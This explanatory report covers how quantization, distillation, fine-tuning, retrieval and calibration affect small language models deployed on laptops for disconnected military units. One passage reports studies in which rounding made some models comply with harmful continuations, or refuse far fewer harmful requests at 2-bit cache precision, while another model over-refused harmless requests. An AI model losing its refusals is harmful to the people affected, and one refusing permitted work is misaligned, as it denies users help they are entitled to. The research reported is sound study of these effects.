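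The collapse at 2 bits occurs in models rounded after training. Maskey and colleagues trained a model with 1-bit weights almost from the start, and it worked.

A rise in perplexity does not always come with lower scores on ordinary tests. When Abstreiter and colleagues ran 4-bit models on their two small boards, perplexity rose for every model, most for the smallest, but scores on common-sense questions did not fall significantly. Many individual answers can still change when the average score does not, and a model's stated confidence may shift as well.

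Abstreiter and colleagues also compared two 4-bit formats, Q4_0 and Q4_K_M. For most models, Q4_0 had higher perplexity but used about 20 to 40% less energy to generate text on the Jetson board's graphics processor. A patrol that can't recharge its batteries might reasonably choose the less accurate format.

### Reasoning and tool use

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so an early mistake can carry through to the end. In tests by Lian and colleagues, Qwen3-4B averaged 72.5% on six sets of reasoning tasks at 16 bits. With GPTQ it scored 71.6% at 4 bits and 67.1% at 3 bits. With AWQ it scored 73.2% at 4 bits but only 45.7% at 3 bits. Its scores on general language and knowledge questions fell by no more than about three points with either method, even at 3 bits. The larger Qwen3-30B scored between 74.6% and 74.8% at 16 bits and with GPTQ at 4 and 3 bits.

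Each set had 100 questions or fewer, so differences of a point or two mean little. Careless conversion had a clearer effect. Simply rounding Qwen3-4B to the nearest 4-bit values lowered its score on a 30-question math competition from 23 correct answers to 15.

Agents may need more precision than models that only answer questions. On a test of calling other programs, Qwen3-30B's score fell from 55.88% at 16 bits to 47.25% at 3 bits with GPTQ, although its average reasoning score did not change. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 52.12% to 31.38%. At 4 bits, both models lost less than two percentage points.

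Heavy quantization can also make a model reason longer. Lotfi and colleagues found that 3-bit AWQ cut the math score of their 1.5-billion-parameter model from 85.6% to 47.0%, while its average reasoning grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. In 52% of its wrong answers, the model reached the right solution and then abandoned it. A 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4.0% on average with the same method. Making words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less likely shortened the reasoning of their quantized models by 12 to 23%, usually without lowering accuracy.

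Longer reasoning uses up the time and battery power that quantization was meant to save. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds on one set of tasks in 16 bits and 292 seconds in 4 bits, even though the 4-bit version produced each token faster.

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reported that quantized models did not write longer answers, which conflicts with what Lotfi and colleagues found. Both groups tested mostly the same models, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement. It may come from the bit widths and methods that each group emphasized. The two studies largely agree that reasoning models lose little accuracy when only their weights are reduced to 4 bits, or when both weights and activations are reduced to 8 bits.

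### Long documents and other languages

A model given an entire technical manual may have to find one line among tens of thousands of words. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, mostly on inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Averaged over all tasks, scores fell by less than one point with 8-bit formats. With 4-bit formats, they fell by 1.8 points for AWQ, 2.7 for GPTQ and 6.9 for the format from the bitsandbytes software library.

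Some failures are much more severe than those averages suggest. On a test of finding facts in long texts in 26 languages, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points with bitsandbytes, while Qwen-2.5 72B, which is almost the same size, gained 0.6. Popular programs for running models use bitsandbytes as their default 4-bit format, so a developer may use it without comparing alternatives.

The same test showed larger losses outside English. Bitsandbytes lowered accuracy by 14 points in widely used languages other than English, while no 4-bit format lowered accuracy in English by more than 4.6 points.

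Very small models at 3 bits do much worse. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, compressed two 3-billion-parameter models using an English-only quantization sample. The perplexity of Qwen2.5-3B rose by a factor of 1.35 in English, 2.12 in Russian, 3.49 in Korean and 4.37 in Arabic. On a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, its score fell from 64.7% to 41.8% in English and from 50.0% to 28.1% in Korean, where guessing would score about 25%. An intelligence section would get little from using such a model to read captured Korean documents, even if the uncompressed model had read Korean reasonably well.

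Thomas then trained a correction of about 7 MB for each language, which raised the Korean score to 35.9%, still far below the parent model's score. Thomas also cites a study of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that found no special harm to other languages under milder quantization. The worst losses therefore seem to occur only when a small model is stored at a very low bit width.

### Invented software packages

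Storing a model in 4 bits can sharply increase how often it invents packages, the ready-made code that programmers download for use in their own software. In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked five Qwen models for commands to install packages for the programming language Go, then counted how many of the suggested packages did not exist. On a set of short programming tasks, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, invented 53.58% of its packages at full precision, 49.21% at 8 bits and 98.78% at 4 bits.

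However, a 7-billion-parameter model's share of invented packages fell from 34.00% to 10.21% at 4 bits on questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. It also suggested far fewer packages, 1,655 instead of 4,185, so it may have named only the ones that were easiest to recall. On the short programming tasks, its share of invented packages was higher at 4 bits (80.16%) than at 8 bits (69.59%).

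The researchers counted a package as real if its web address responded, so they may have counted some real packages as fake. They also made all their 4-bit variants with bitsandbytes, the format that did worst in the tests by Mekala and colleagues. The jump to 98.78% came from using one conversion method on a tiny model that was already wrong more than half the time, so it is not a reliable guide to other 4-bit models.

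Members of a cut-off unit cannot download packages, but they may ask a model for other exact strings, such as a part number or a radio frequency, where one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. Haque and colleagues did not test such questions, but their results are a good reason to test them before anyone relies on a small 4-bit model for the answers.

### Changes in what a model refuses

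Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and quantization can make the models more or less likely to do so. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. After 4-bit rounding, one more readily continued a harmful reply that someone else had started. Another refused more requests, including harmless ones worded like attempts to get around its rules. The third showed no significant change.

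Kaya then added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors to the weights of the two affected models. On average these had almost no effect, so the shifts came from the particular pattern of rounding. Another common 4-bit format caused no shift in either model, and 8-bit versions showed no shift.

Rounding the key-value cache can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, but mainly at very low precision. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of harmful requests with a 16-bit cache and 73.1% with a 4-bit cache, but only 13.4% with a 2-bit cache. For a medic, the opposite change could be worse, if a model began to refuse questions about blast injuries that it would have answered before rounding.

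### More parameters or more bits

Since memory is usually the limit, a developer often has to choose between a large model at low precision and a smaller one at high precision. Maskey and colleagues trained three models whose weights each took up about 7.8 GB:

| Model | General knowledge | Grade-school math | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, 16 bits | 33.21% | 27.90% | 88.8 |
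| 12 billion, 4 bits | 50.86% | 48.52% | 79.3 |
| 31 billion, 1 bit | 51.61% | 45.26% | 60.7 |

The 12-billion-parameter model clearly beat the small one and ran almost as fast. The 31-billion-parameter model, stored at 1 bit, had mixed results and ran more slowly. Both low-bit models were trained with quantization for nearly all of their training. The training data was also kept equivalent, so the larger models needed much more computing to train. A defense company that downloads a finished model and rounds its weights should not expect to match the 1-bit result.

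*Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison with finished models from the Qwen3 family, quantized with GPTQ. On difficult science questions that depend heavily on knowledge, 4 bits generally gave the best accuracy for the memory used. On competition math, using more bits was worth the memory. The 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits (8.94 GB) consistently beat the 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits (9.30 GB), and the 14-billion-parameter model at 8 bits (15.5 GB) beat the 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits (18 GB).

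Long answers complicate the choice of model and precision because they need a large key-value cache, which quantizing the weights does not shrink. At 4 bits, the weights of Qwen3-4B occupy 2.49 GB, but the cache for a 32,000-token answer takes another 4.42 GB. On a 16 GB laptop, a staff officer who mostly asks factual questions would probably do better with the 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, while the 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits may be safer for working out fuel and loads step by step.

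## What a small model can and cannot know

A small model can nearly match a much larger one in mathematics and still know far fewer facts. It can use one method to solve many equations, but it has to store each fact, such as the fuel capacity of a particular generator, separately. This gap matters more to units cut off from the network than to office users, because those units can look up what their model never learned only if someone loaded the right documents beforehand.

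### Learning from a larger model

Developers make many small models by distillation, which means training a small model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Ordinary training text gives only one correct next token at each step, while the teacher gives a probability for every possible token, so the student also learns which other tokens are plausible.

Suppose the text so far reads "The M1 Abrams tank has a", and only three words could plausibly follow:

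| Next word | Teacher | Student at first | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| turbine | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| diesel | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| gasoline | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The distillation loss measures how far the student's probabilities (q) are from the teacher's (p):

distillation loss = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

At first the loss is 0.554 − 0.201 − 0.018 = 0.335. After training it is about 0.002, and it would be zero if the two columns matched exactly. Many developers combine it with the ordinary training loss:

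total loss = a × T² × distillation loss + (1 − a) × −ln(q of the correct token)

Here a is a weight between 0 and 1, and T is a "temperature" that flattens both sets of probabilities before they are compared. At T = 2 the teacher's probabilities become 0.61, 0.29 and 0.10, so the student learns more from the less likely words. Flattening also makes the corrections smaller, and the factor T² compensates for this. An image detector can learn from a larger one in the same way, with labels such as "truck" and "tank" instead of words.

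A student model learns its teacher's style more easily than its facts because the training loss is an average over a huge amount of text. For example, in the sentence "The generator's tank holds 57 liters," a student that has learned the pattern of such sentences will predict nearly every word correctly. If it spreads its probability evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 100, it gives 57 a probability of 0.01, and its loss on that token is −ln(0.01) = 4.6. Learning the figure would remove that loss only in text about this generator, while learning the sentence pattern lowers the loss in every description of a fuel tank. When the student has few parameters, training therefore favors the pattern, and the student may write "holds 45 liters" as fluently as the teacher writes "holds 57 liters."

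### Two models that differ mainly in size

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models of August 2025 show the effect clearly because they share the same basic design, but the larger has about 5.6 times as many parameters. OpenAI published these scores for both. The first five rows are for the highest reasoning setting, without outside tools.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Competition math (AIME 2025) | 91.7% | 92.5% |
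| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 85.3% | 90.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 42.5% | 57.6% |
| Harder health conversations (HealthBench Hard) | 10.8% | 30.0% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 6.7% | 16.8% |
| Facts about people (PersonQA) | 15.5% | 29.8% |

The smaller and larger models' math scores differ by less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. On the harder health conversations, which are graded against criteria that physicians wrote, the larger model scores almost three times as high. Those conversations also test judgment and communication, so missing facts may not explain the whole gap. SimpleQA is closer to a pure test of recall, and the larger model answers two and a half times as many of its questions correctly.

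Reasoning for longer improves the small model gpt-oss-20b much more at math than at medicine. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, its score on AIME 2025 rose from 37.1% to 91.7%. On HealthBench Hard, its score rose from 9.0% to 12.9% at the medium setting, then fell to 10.8% at the highest. The larger model improved steadily on the same test, from 22.8% to 30.0%, perhaps because it had more medical knowledge to reason with.

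The extra reasoning also takes time. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b averaged more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem. FitzGerald and colleagues measured the same model at 23 tokens per second on a MacBook Air and 95 on a more powerful MacBook Pro. At those speeds, one problem would take over 14 minutes on the Air and about three and a half on the Pro.

When the small model lacks a fact, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. It answered 91.4% of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly and left fewer than 2% unanswered, while the larger model answered 78.2% incorrectly. The smaller model also falls further behind in less common languages. On a multiple-choice test professionally translated into 14 languages, it trailed the larger model by 4.4 points in French, 11.6 in Swahili and 12.3 in Yoruba.

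### How many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people and trained models on their biographies to measure how much a model can memorize. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a place of work. Because the researchers had drawn nearly all these details at random, they could calculate how much information the biographies contained. A birth date, for example, was one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits.

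Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites another estimate of about 3.6 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, gpt-oss-20b, with 20.9 billion parameters, could hold about 42 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits. The model could in theory store three times that much, but it answered only one in 15 SimpleQA questions correctly.

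Repetition probably explains much of this. The figure of 2 bits applies only when the training text states each fact about 1,000 times, in varied wording. With 100 repetitions, it fell to 1 bit. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that a model could hardly memorize facts accurately in fewer than about 35 passes through the data, while general training usually makes only one. A famous tank's country of origin appears on thousands of web pages, but the torque setting for one bolt in its gearbox may appear in a single manual.

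Junk text in the training data reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. When seven out of every eight training tokens were junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk, even though the text stated each useful fact 100 times. When a special marker was put in front of the useful passages, they stored half as much. A developer could try something similar with official manuals, for instance by starting each passage with the name of the publication.

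The same experiments give a reason to be careful with 4-bit storage. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits with GPTQ cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At those capacities, 8 GB of memory holds more facts as 8 billion parameters at 8 bits (16 billion bits) than as 16 billion parameters at 4 bits (about 11 billion). In Kim and colleagues' tests of finished models, however, 4 bits was generally best for questions that depend on knowledge. The results probably differ because Allen-Zhu and Li had filled their models to the limit, whereas ordinary training leaves spare capacity that can absorb some rounding error.

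### Rare facts don't get cheaper

Small models improve every year, and Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested whether they are also catching up on facts. The test used 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many were about when an institution was founded or what a particular computer scientist works on, facts that nobody can deduce. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy overall and almost 30 on questions of middling obscurity. Moving from a phone-sized model to one on a vehicle server should therefore help most with facts of middling obscurity.

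Newer models did no better at recalling facts than older ones of the same size. Li estimated a gain of 0.13 points per month, too small to distinguish from zero. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points per month. This difference is the best evidence that developers keep finding ways to fit more reasoning, but not more facts, into a given number of parameters.

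Li also used the study's results to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. Benjamin and Lawrence checked the first version of the study and found that these estimates were far too high. The published code had inflated small models' scores, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Their corrections lowered the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li has since changed the scoring and removed 89 questions. The lack of progress over time, which matters more here than the size of GPT-5.5, held in every check that Benjamin and Lawrence made.

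Li also found that in mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss, the total number of parameters predicts knowledge better than the number active for each token, so a fast edge model need not contain less knowledge. Reasoning before answering raised scores by only about 2 points on average and did not help on the most obscure questions.

Whether a model remembers a fact depends more on how often people write that fact down than on how famous its subject is. For the best-known institutions and places in Li's set, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. Models also gave wrong answers to 37 to 47% of questions about years, compared with less than 1% of questions about capitals, because almost any four-digit number looks plausible. Li did not test military facts, but weights, ranges and radio frequencies have the same two problems, since few texts state them and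 a wrong number looks much like a right one.

Distillation can pass on errors too. When two versions of the same model both got an obscure question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer roughly 30 to 55% of the time, while unrelated models almost never did. ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, shared 36 to 50% of its errors with each of several other companies' models. Li suspects that Baidu trained it on those models' outputs. Two models from different suppliers may therefore give the same false answer because both learned it from the same teacher model.

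### Small models in late 2026

The best small models now score close to some very large ones on general tests. Willison noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) that a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba finished one point behind two others with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters on the index, which combines tests in areas such as coding and science. At 4.25 bits per parameter, the Alibaba model's weights take up about 14 GB and fit on a 32 GB laptop, while the 1.7-trillion-parameter model would need about 900 GB, more than even a large field data node has.

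The three models score nearly the same on that index but may differ in how much they know. If they follow Li's trend, the 27-billion-parameter model would score about 23 points lower on the rare-fact questions than the 753-billion-parameter model, and 29 points lower than the largest. These are rough estimates, because individual models can fall well above or below the trend.

Small models also no longer need long reasoning to be useful. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in April that an earlier Alibaba model of the same size, Qwen3.5 27B, lost only 5 points and produced a quarter as many tokens when it answered without reasoning first. On a battery-powered laptop, the reduction in tokens might well justify the lower score.

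Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B highest in that size range. Both are Chinese, so American units get little benefit from them. A common alternative, gpt-oss-20b, is 16 months old.

### Wrong answers and missing ones

AA-Omniscience, a test by the same company, separates what a model knows from how often it guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, engineering and other professional fields. The instructions tell each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is

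100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

so a model that is right as often as it is wrong gets zero. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not get right.

Larger open-weight models answered more questions correctly, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, which has 9 billion parameters, scored better overall than some models of its size and some larger ones. Comparisons of hallucination rates also depend heavily on how the rate is defined. Applying the formula used here to OpenAI's own PersonQA figures gives gpt-oss-20b a rate of 63% and gpt-oss-120b a rate of 70%. The larger model answered more questions about people correctly, but it was more likely to guess when it didn't have the answer.

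Scores have risen a great deal since that first round, when only three of 36 models got above zero. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in use since October 2026, with a score of 54, even though this version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. In the first round, Jackson and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate of just 26% made it more reliable than gpt-oss-120b, a model of similar accuracy. A model that knows fairly little can evidently still decline instead of inventing an answer. But a soldier who needs the answer still doesn't have it, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth in the original ranking.

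### Fine-tuning on military documents

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on material from one field. For an assistant, this material is usually a large set of questions with good answers. At each step the software compares the model's prediction with the next token of the answer and adjusts the parameters slightly. This can teach a model Army abbreviations, the layout of an operations order, and which points an instructor would expect in an answer, but it is less certain how many new facts it adds.

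FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI describe the process for EdgeRunner 20B, their version of gpt-oss-20b. Software first split military documents into chunks. One language model summarized each document, and a second used the summary and the chunks to write questions and answers. A third then accepted, repaired or rejected each pair, leaving 1.6 million records.

The team ran more than 40 full fine-tuning experiments and found that small adjustments worked best. An otherwise identical run with adjustments ten times larger made about twice as many errors on their general military test and more than four times as many on their infantry test. Adding worked-out reasoning from gpt-oss-120b to the records also made the results worse. The final model kept nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's general ability. Its one significant loss was in grade-school math at the lowest reasoning setting.

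The paper describes its aim as "knowledge injection", but its results leave doubt about how much knowledge the model gained. The final model saw each record ten times, far fewer than the 100 to 1,000 repetitions in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Those experiments trained models from scratch, and a model that already knows the subject may learn faster. Even so, a run with a single pass made only 1.6% more errors on the 5,000-question test at the medium reasoning setting, which is within the margin of error. If the extra passes had taught the model many new facts, the gap should have been larger. The paper also gives no military scores for the original gpt-oss-20b, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the fine-tuning improved it.

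### EdgeRunner's claim to match GPT-5

EdgeRunner 20B is the most prominent case of a military model that runs on a laptop and supposedly equals a frontier model. Its developer wrote four sets of questions and used them to compare the model with OpenAI's GPT-5 at three reasoning settings. Neither model could consult documents. A judge model, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct or incorrect.

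| Test | Questions | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | Tie | Tie | Win |
| Combat medic | 446 | Tie | Tie | Loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | Loss | Win | Win |

EdgeRunner 20B won three comparisons, tied seven and lost two. A tie means only that the test found no statistically significant difference, which doesn't show that the models are equally good. On the medic test at medium reasoning, EdgeRunner 20B made 32% more errors than GPT-5, with a standard error of 22 points. On the cyber test it made 39% more, with a standard error of 56. Both results count as ties, but the real differences could be large.

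Making twelve comparisons also raises the likelihood that at least one win is due to chance. Only three results pass a strict correction that divides the usual 5% threshold by twelve: the win on general knowledge at medium reasoning, the loss on the same test at low reasoning, and the loss on combat medicine. The win amounts to 5.4% fewer errors, but its absolute size is unclear because the company published relative errors and kept the actual scores secret. If GPT-5 had missed 200 of every 1,000 questions, EdgeRunner 20B would have missed 189.

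EdgeRunner 20B's loss to GPT-5 on combat medicine deserves the most attention. With both models set to high reasoning, EdgeRunner 20B made about 69% more errors. Its error rate also rose with each increase in reasoning effort, while GPT-5's fell. The margins of error are wide, but gpt-oss-20b had also gained little from longer reasoning on HealthBench Hard. The slowest, highest-effort setting therefore may not give a medic the safest advice.

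The tests may also favor the company's own model. For three of the four, the company adapted the software that had produced its training records and used the same kind of official documents. The team removed identical and very similar questions, but a differently worded question about the same paragraph could get through. Familiarity with the style of the answers is also an advantage. One published example asks how "systemic disruption" helps defeat an enemy in a city, and the reference answer is a list of three mechanisms with sub-points. A model trained on thousands of such answers has a better idea of which points the judge will look for, whether or not its advice would be more useful to a commander.

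The paper also makes a reasonable case. It accepts that small models may be worse overall and argues only that a specialized one can keep up on the tasks soldiers need. Three Army officers with over 45 years of combined experience checked the three tests written with AI help, and a former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth without AI. The company says it keeps the questions secret for national security reasons, and it invites American service members and civil servants to audit them. It is also preparing tests written entirely by humans, including one for medics. Soldiers also can't use GPT-5 when the link is down or the material is too secret to send over a public network.

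The results make it plausible that a tuned 20-billion-parameter model can answer short doctrine questions about as well as GPT-5 without documents. They do not support the same claim for medicine, and 142 questions are too few to judge cyber operations. Publishing a sample of the questions would help outsiders assess the results. Artificial Analysis released a tenth of the questions in its first AA-Omniscience set, and it reports that 86 models' scores on the current version's public and private questions agree almost perfectly.

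### Looking facts up in a local library

A model can use a fact it hasn't memorized if the device stores a page that contains it. Retrieval software cuts each manual into passages beforehand and converts every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a soldier asks a question, the software converts the question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and gives them to the model along with the question. EdgeRunner's product works this way and adds links to the passages so the user can check the answer.

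A library of 100,000 manual pages, at about 3,000 characters per page, takes up roughly 300 MB, less than the weights of a one-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. It also stores a torque setting that appears on only one page as reliably as one that appears on a thousand, while a small model is worst at remembering facts that appear so rarely. OpenAI says that looking things up tends to reduce hallucination in the gpt-oss models, though it recommends nothing specific for military use.

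Reading retrieved text adds some delay. FitzGerald and colleagues assume about 2,000 tokens of retrieved text per question and a total input of 10,890 tokens, including instructions and the earlier conversation. At the speeds they measured, a MacBook Air would take about 30 seconds to process this input before it began to answer, and a MacBook Pro would take under 7 seconds. Software can shorten the delay by reusing work from earlier turns.

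Retrieval fails most obviously when nobody loaded the needed document onto the device. A unit that captures an unfamiliar vehicle, for example, may have no manual for it. With an old manual, the model can cite its source correctly but still give an outdated figure.

The search can also miss a relevant passage. A medic might ask about "TXA" when the manual uses the drug's full name, "tranexamic acid". Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand context and acronyms to search well, and that models with little knowledge of their own have trouble with this. They also note that models that misjudge their own knowledge may skip a search they need. A developer can prevent skipped searches by making the software search on every question. Poor searches are harder to fix, since a small model is weakest at searching in the specialized subjects where it most needs to search. An easy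 partial remedy would be a list of military abbreviations that the software expands before each search.

Finding a relevant passage is not always enough. Manuals often cover several versions of a vehicle, and the search may return the table for the wrong version. Converting a printed table to plain text can separate the numbers from their headings. Long inputs also cause the losses that Mekala and colleagues found with some 4-bit formats. Some questions have no single passage that answers them. If an engine loses power only on steep slopes, someone has to connect the symptom with the fuel system before the right page can help the mechanic.

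For a critical figure, such as a drug dose or a safe distance from an explosion, the safest design may be to use the model only to find the page. The software can then show the soldier the original table, with its title and date, so nobody has to trust the model to copy the number correctly.

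## Confidence, abstention and checking without reachback

A soldier cut off from the network cannot send an edge model's doubtful answer to a stronger model or a specialist. Software on the device can still estimate how likely the answer is to be right and withhold it if that likelihood is low. It can also check the answer against something else the unit has. Small models usually give poor estimates unless trained to do so well, and a check that reuses the same model will miss many of that model's errors.

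Software can estimate a model's confidence in several ways. For a multiple-choice question, it reads the probability that the model gives each option. For free text, it can average the probabilities of the answer's tokens, ask the model to state a percentage, or show the model its own answer and compare the probabilities of the replies "True" and "False". These methods can give different figures for the same answer, so a threshold chosen for one may not suit another.

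### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester asks the model questions with known answers, groups the answers by confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Here is an invented model that has answered 200 questions:

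| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.85 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.045 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.12. The model is overconfident in every group, and overall its average confidence is 79% but it is right 67% of the time.

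AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The model in the table scores 0.64.

A model can score perfectly on either ECE or AUROC and badly on the other. If the model gave every answer a confidence of 0.67, matching its accuracy, its ECE would be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and users could not pick out wrong answers by their confidence. If it gave 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, its AUROC would be perfect, but its ECE would be about 0.32.

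Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor ranking. A developer who has the table above can make the software display 0.80 whenever the model's confidence is 0.95. That correction doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't help separate right answers from wrong ones if the model assigns both the same confidence.

### When a model should answer

Suppose a right answer gains b points, a wrong one costs c points, and abstaining scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, then

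expected score from answering = p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is at least zero when

p ≥ c ÷ (b + c)

With b = 1 and c = 9, the threshold is 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9, because one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones. A tool that drafts routine messages for an officer to correct might have b = 1 and c = 1, so it should answer whenever its answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

The rule works only if p is accurate. At a threshold of 0.9, the overconfident model in the table answers the 60 questions in its top group. It gets 48 right and 12 wrong, for a score of 48 − 108 = −60, which is worse than never answering. With corrected confidence figures, no group reaches 0.9, so the model abstains on every question. An underconfident model abstains when it should answer. If it reports 0.85 on 100 questions and would get 95 of them right, it withholds answers worth 95 − 45 = 50 points.

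Abstaining may also do harm in the field, because a medic with a bleeding casualty has to act and may choose badly without help. If abstaining loses d points, the threshold falls to (c − d) ÷ (b + c). With d = 2, it is 0.7 instead of 0.9. Somebody has to choose these values for each task before the unit deploys, because a single setting for the whole device will be wrong for some tasks.

Stating a confidence threshold in the model's instructions is not enough to make it abstain reliably. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to answer trivia questions only if it was at least 65% or 85% sure. On average, it answered 79% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong.

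### Teaching small models to abstain

*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested an abstention method that needs no training. Four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters answered each multiple-choice question twice, the second time with "I don't know" as an extra option. If a model's choice changed in any way, the software treated the reply as an abstention.

| Method | Wrong answers shown | Wrong answers shown plus right answers withheld |
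|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 40.25% | 40.25% |
| Ask once, with "I don't know" as an option | 38.00% | 38.00% |
| Ask the model to verify its answer | 32.56% | 32.56% |
| Second Guess | 20.12% | 29.44% |

Out of 100 questions, Second Guess withheld about 20 wrong answers and 9 right ones. The identical figures for self-verification would mean it never withheld a right answer, which is surprising. If that is an error in the table, Second Guess's advantage is larger than it appears.

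The models rarely chose "I don't know". On one set of questions, adding that option led Qwen3-4B to change 23 of its wrong answers, 2 of them to "I don't know" and 21 to other options. Switching answers was the useful sign of doubt. It remained useful after fine-tuning, which made the models more confident and their token probabilities a poor guide to their errors. This matters because most military AI products are fine-tuned.

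Second Guess is still far too weak for high-stakes questions. With b = 1 and c = 9, it would score about −131 points per 100 questions, which is better than −303 for asking once but much worse than not answering at all. It helped least where a model was already strong. The study covered only multiple-choice questions that the models answered without reasoning first.

Training can improve on corrected confidence figures. Terven and colleagues added a selector, a small set of extra parameters trained to judge whether a proposed answer is right. With the selector, the system answered 31% of the trivia questions and got 14.5% of those wrong. With the original model's corrected confidence figures, it answered only 20% and got 23% of those wrong. Training three versions of the selector took less than two hours in total on one computer with 128 GB of memory.

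The selector did much worse on questions that people had typed into Google. The system answered fewer than 10% of them and got 43% of those wrong, so it scored below zero, which is the score for always abstaining. The automatic grading rejected some right answers in unexpected wording, but correcting a sample of the grades did not bring the score above zero. The researchers had trained the selector and set its confidence scale on trivia questions alone. A military developer who uses only textbook questions for this could see a similar drop on soldiers' real questions, even without unfamiliar battlefield conditions.

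A model can also learn to state its own confidence accurately. Training that rewards only right answers encourages guessing, since a guess sometimes earns a point and an admission of ignorance never does. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward instead:

reward = r − (stated confidence − r)²

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, stating 0.3 costs it 0.21 points on average, while stating 0.9 costs 0.57. Over many problems, honest figures earn the most.

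They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on math problems, then tested it on 100 very hard ones and on SimpleQA's short factual questions. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

| Model | Math: right | Math: calibration error | Math: AUROC | Facts: right | Facts: calibration error | Facts: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
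| Qwen3-4B, trained | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 |
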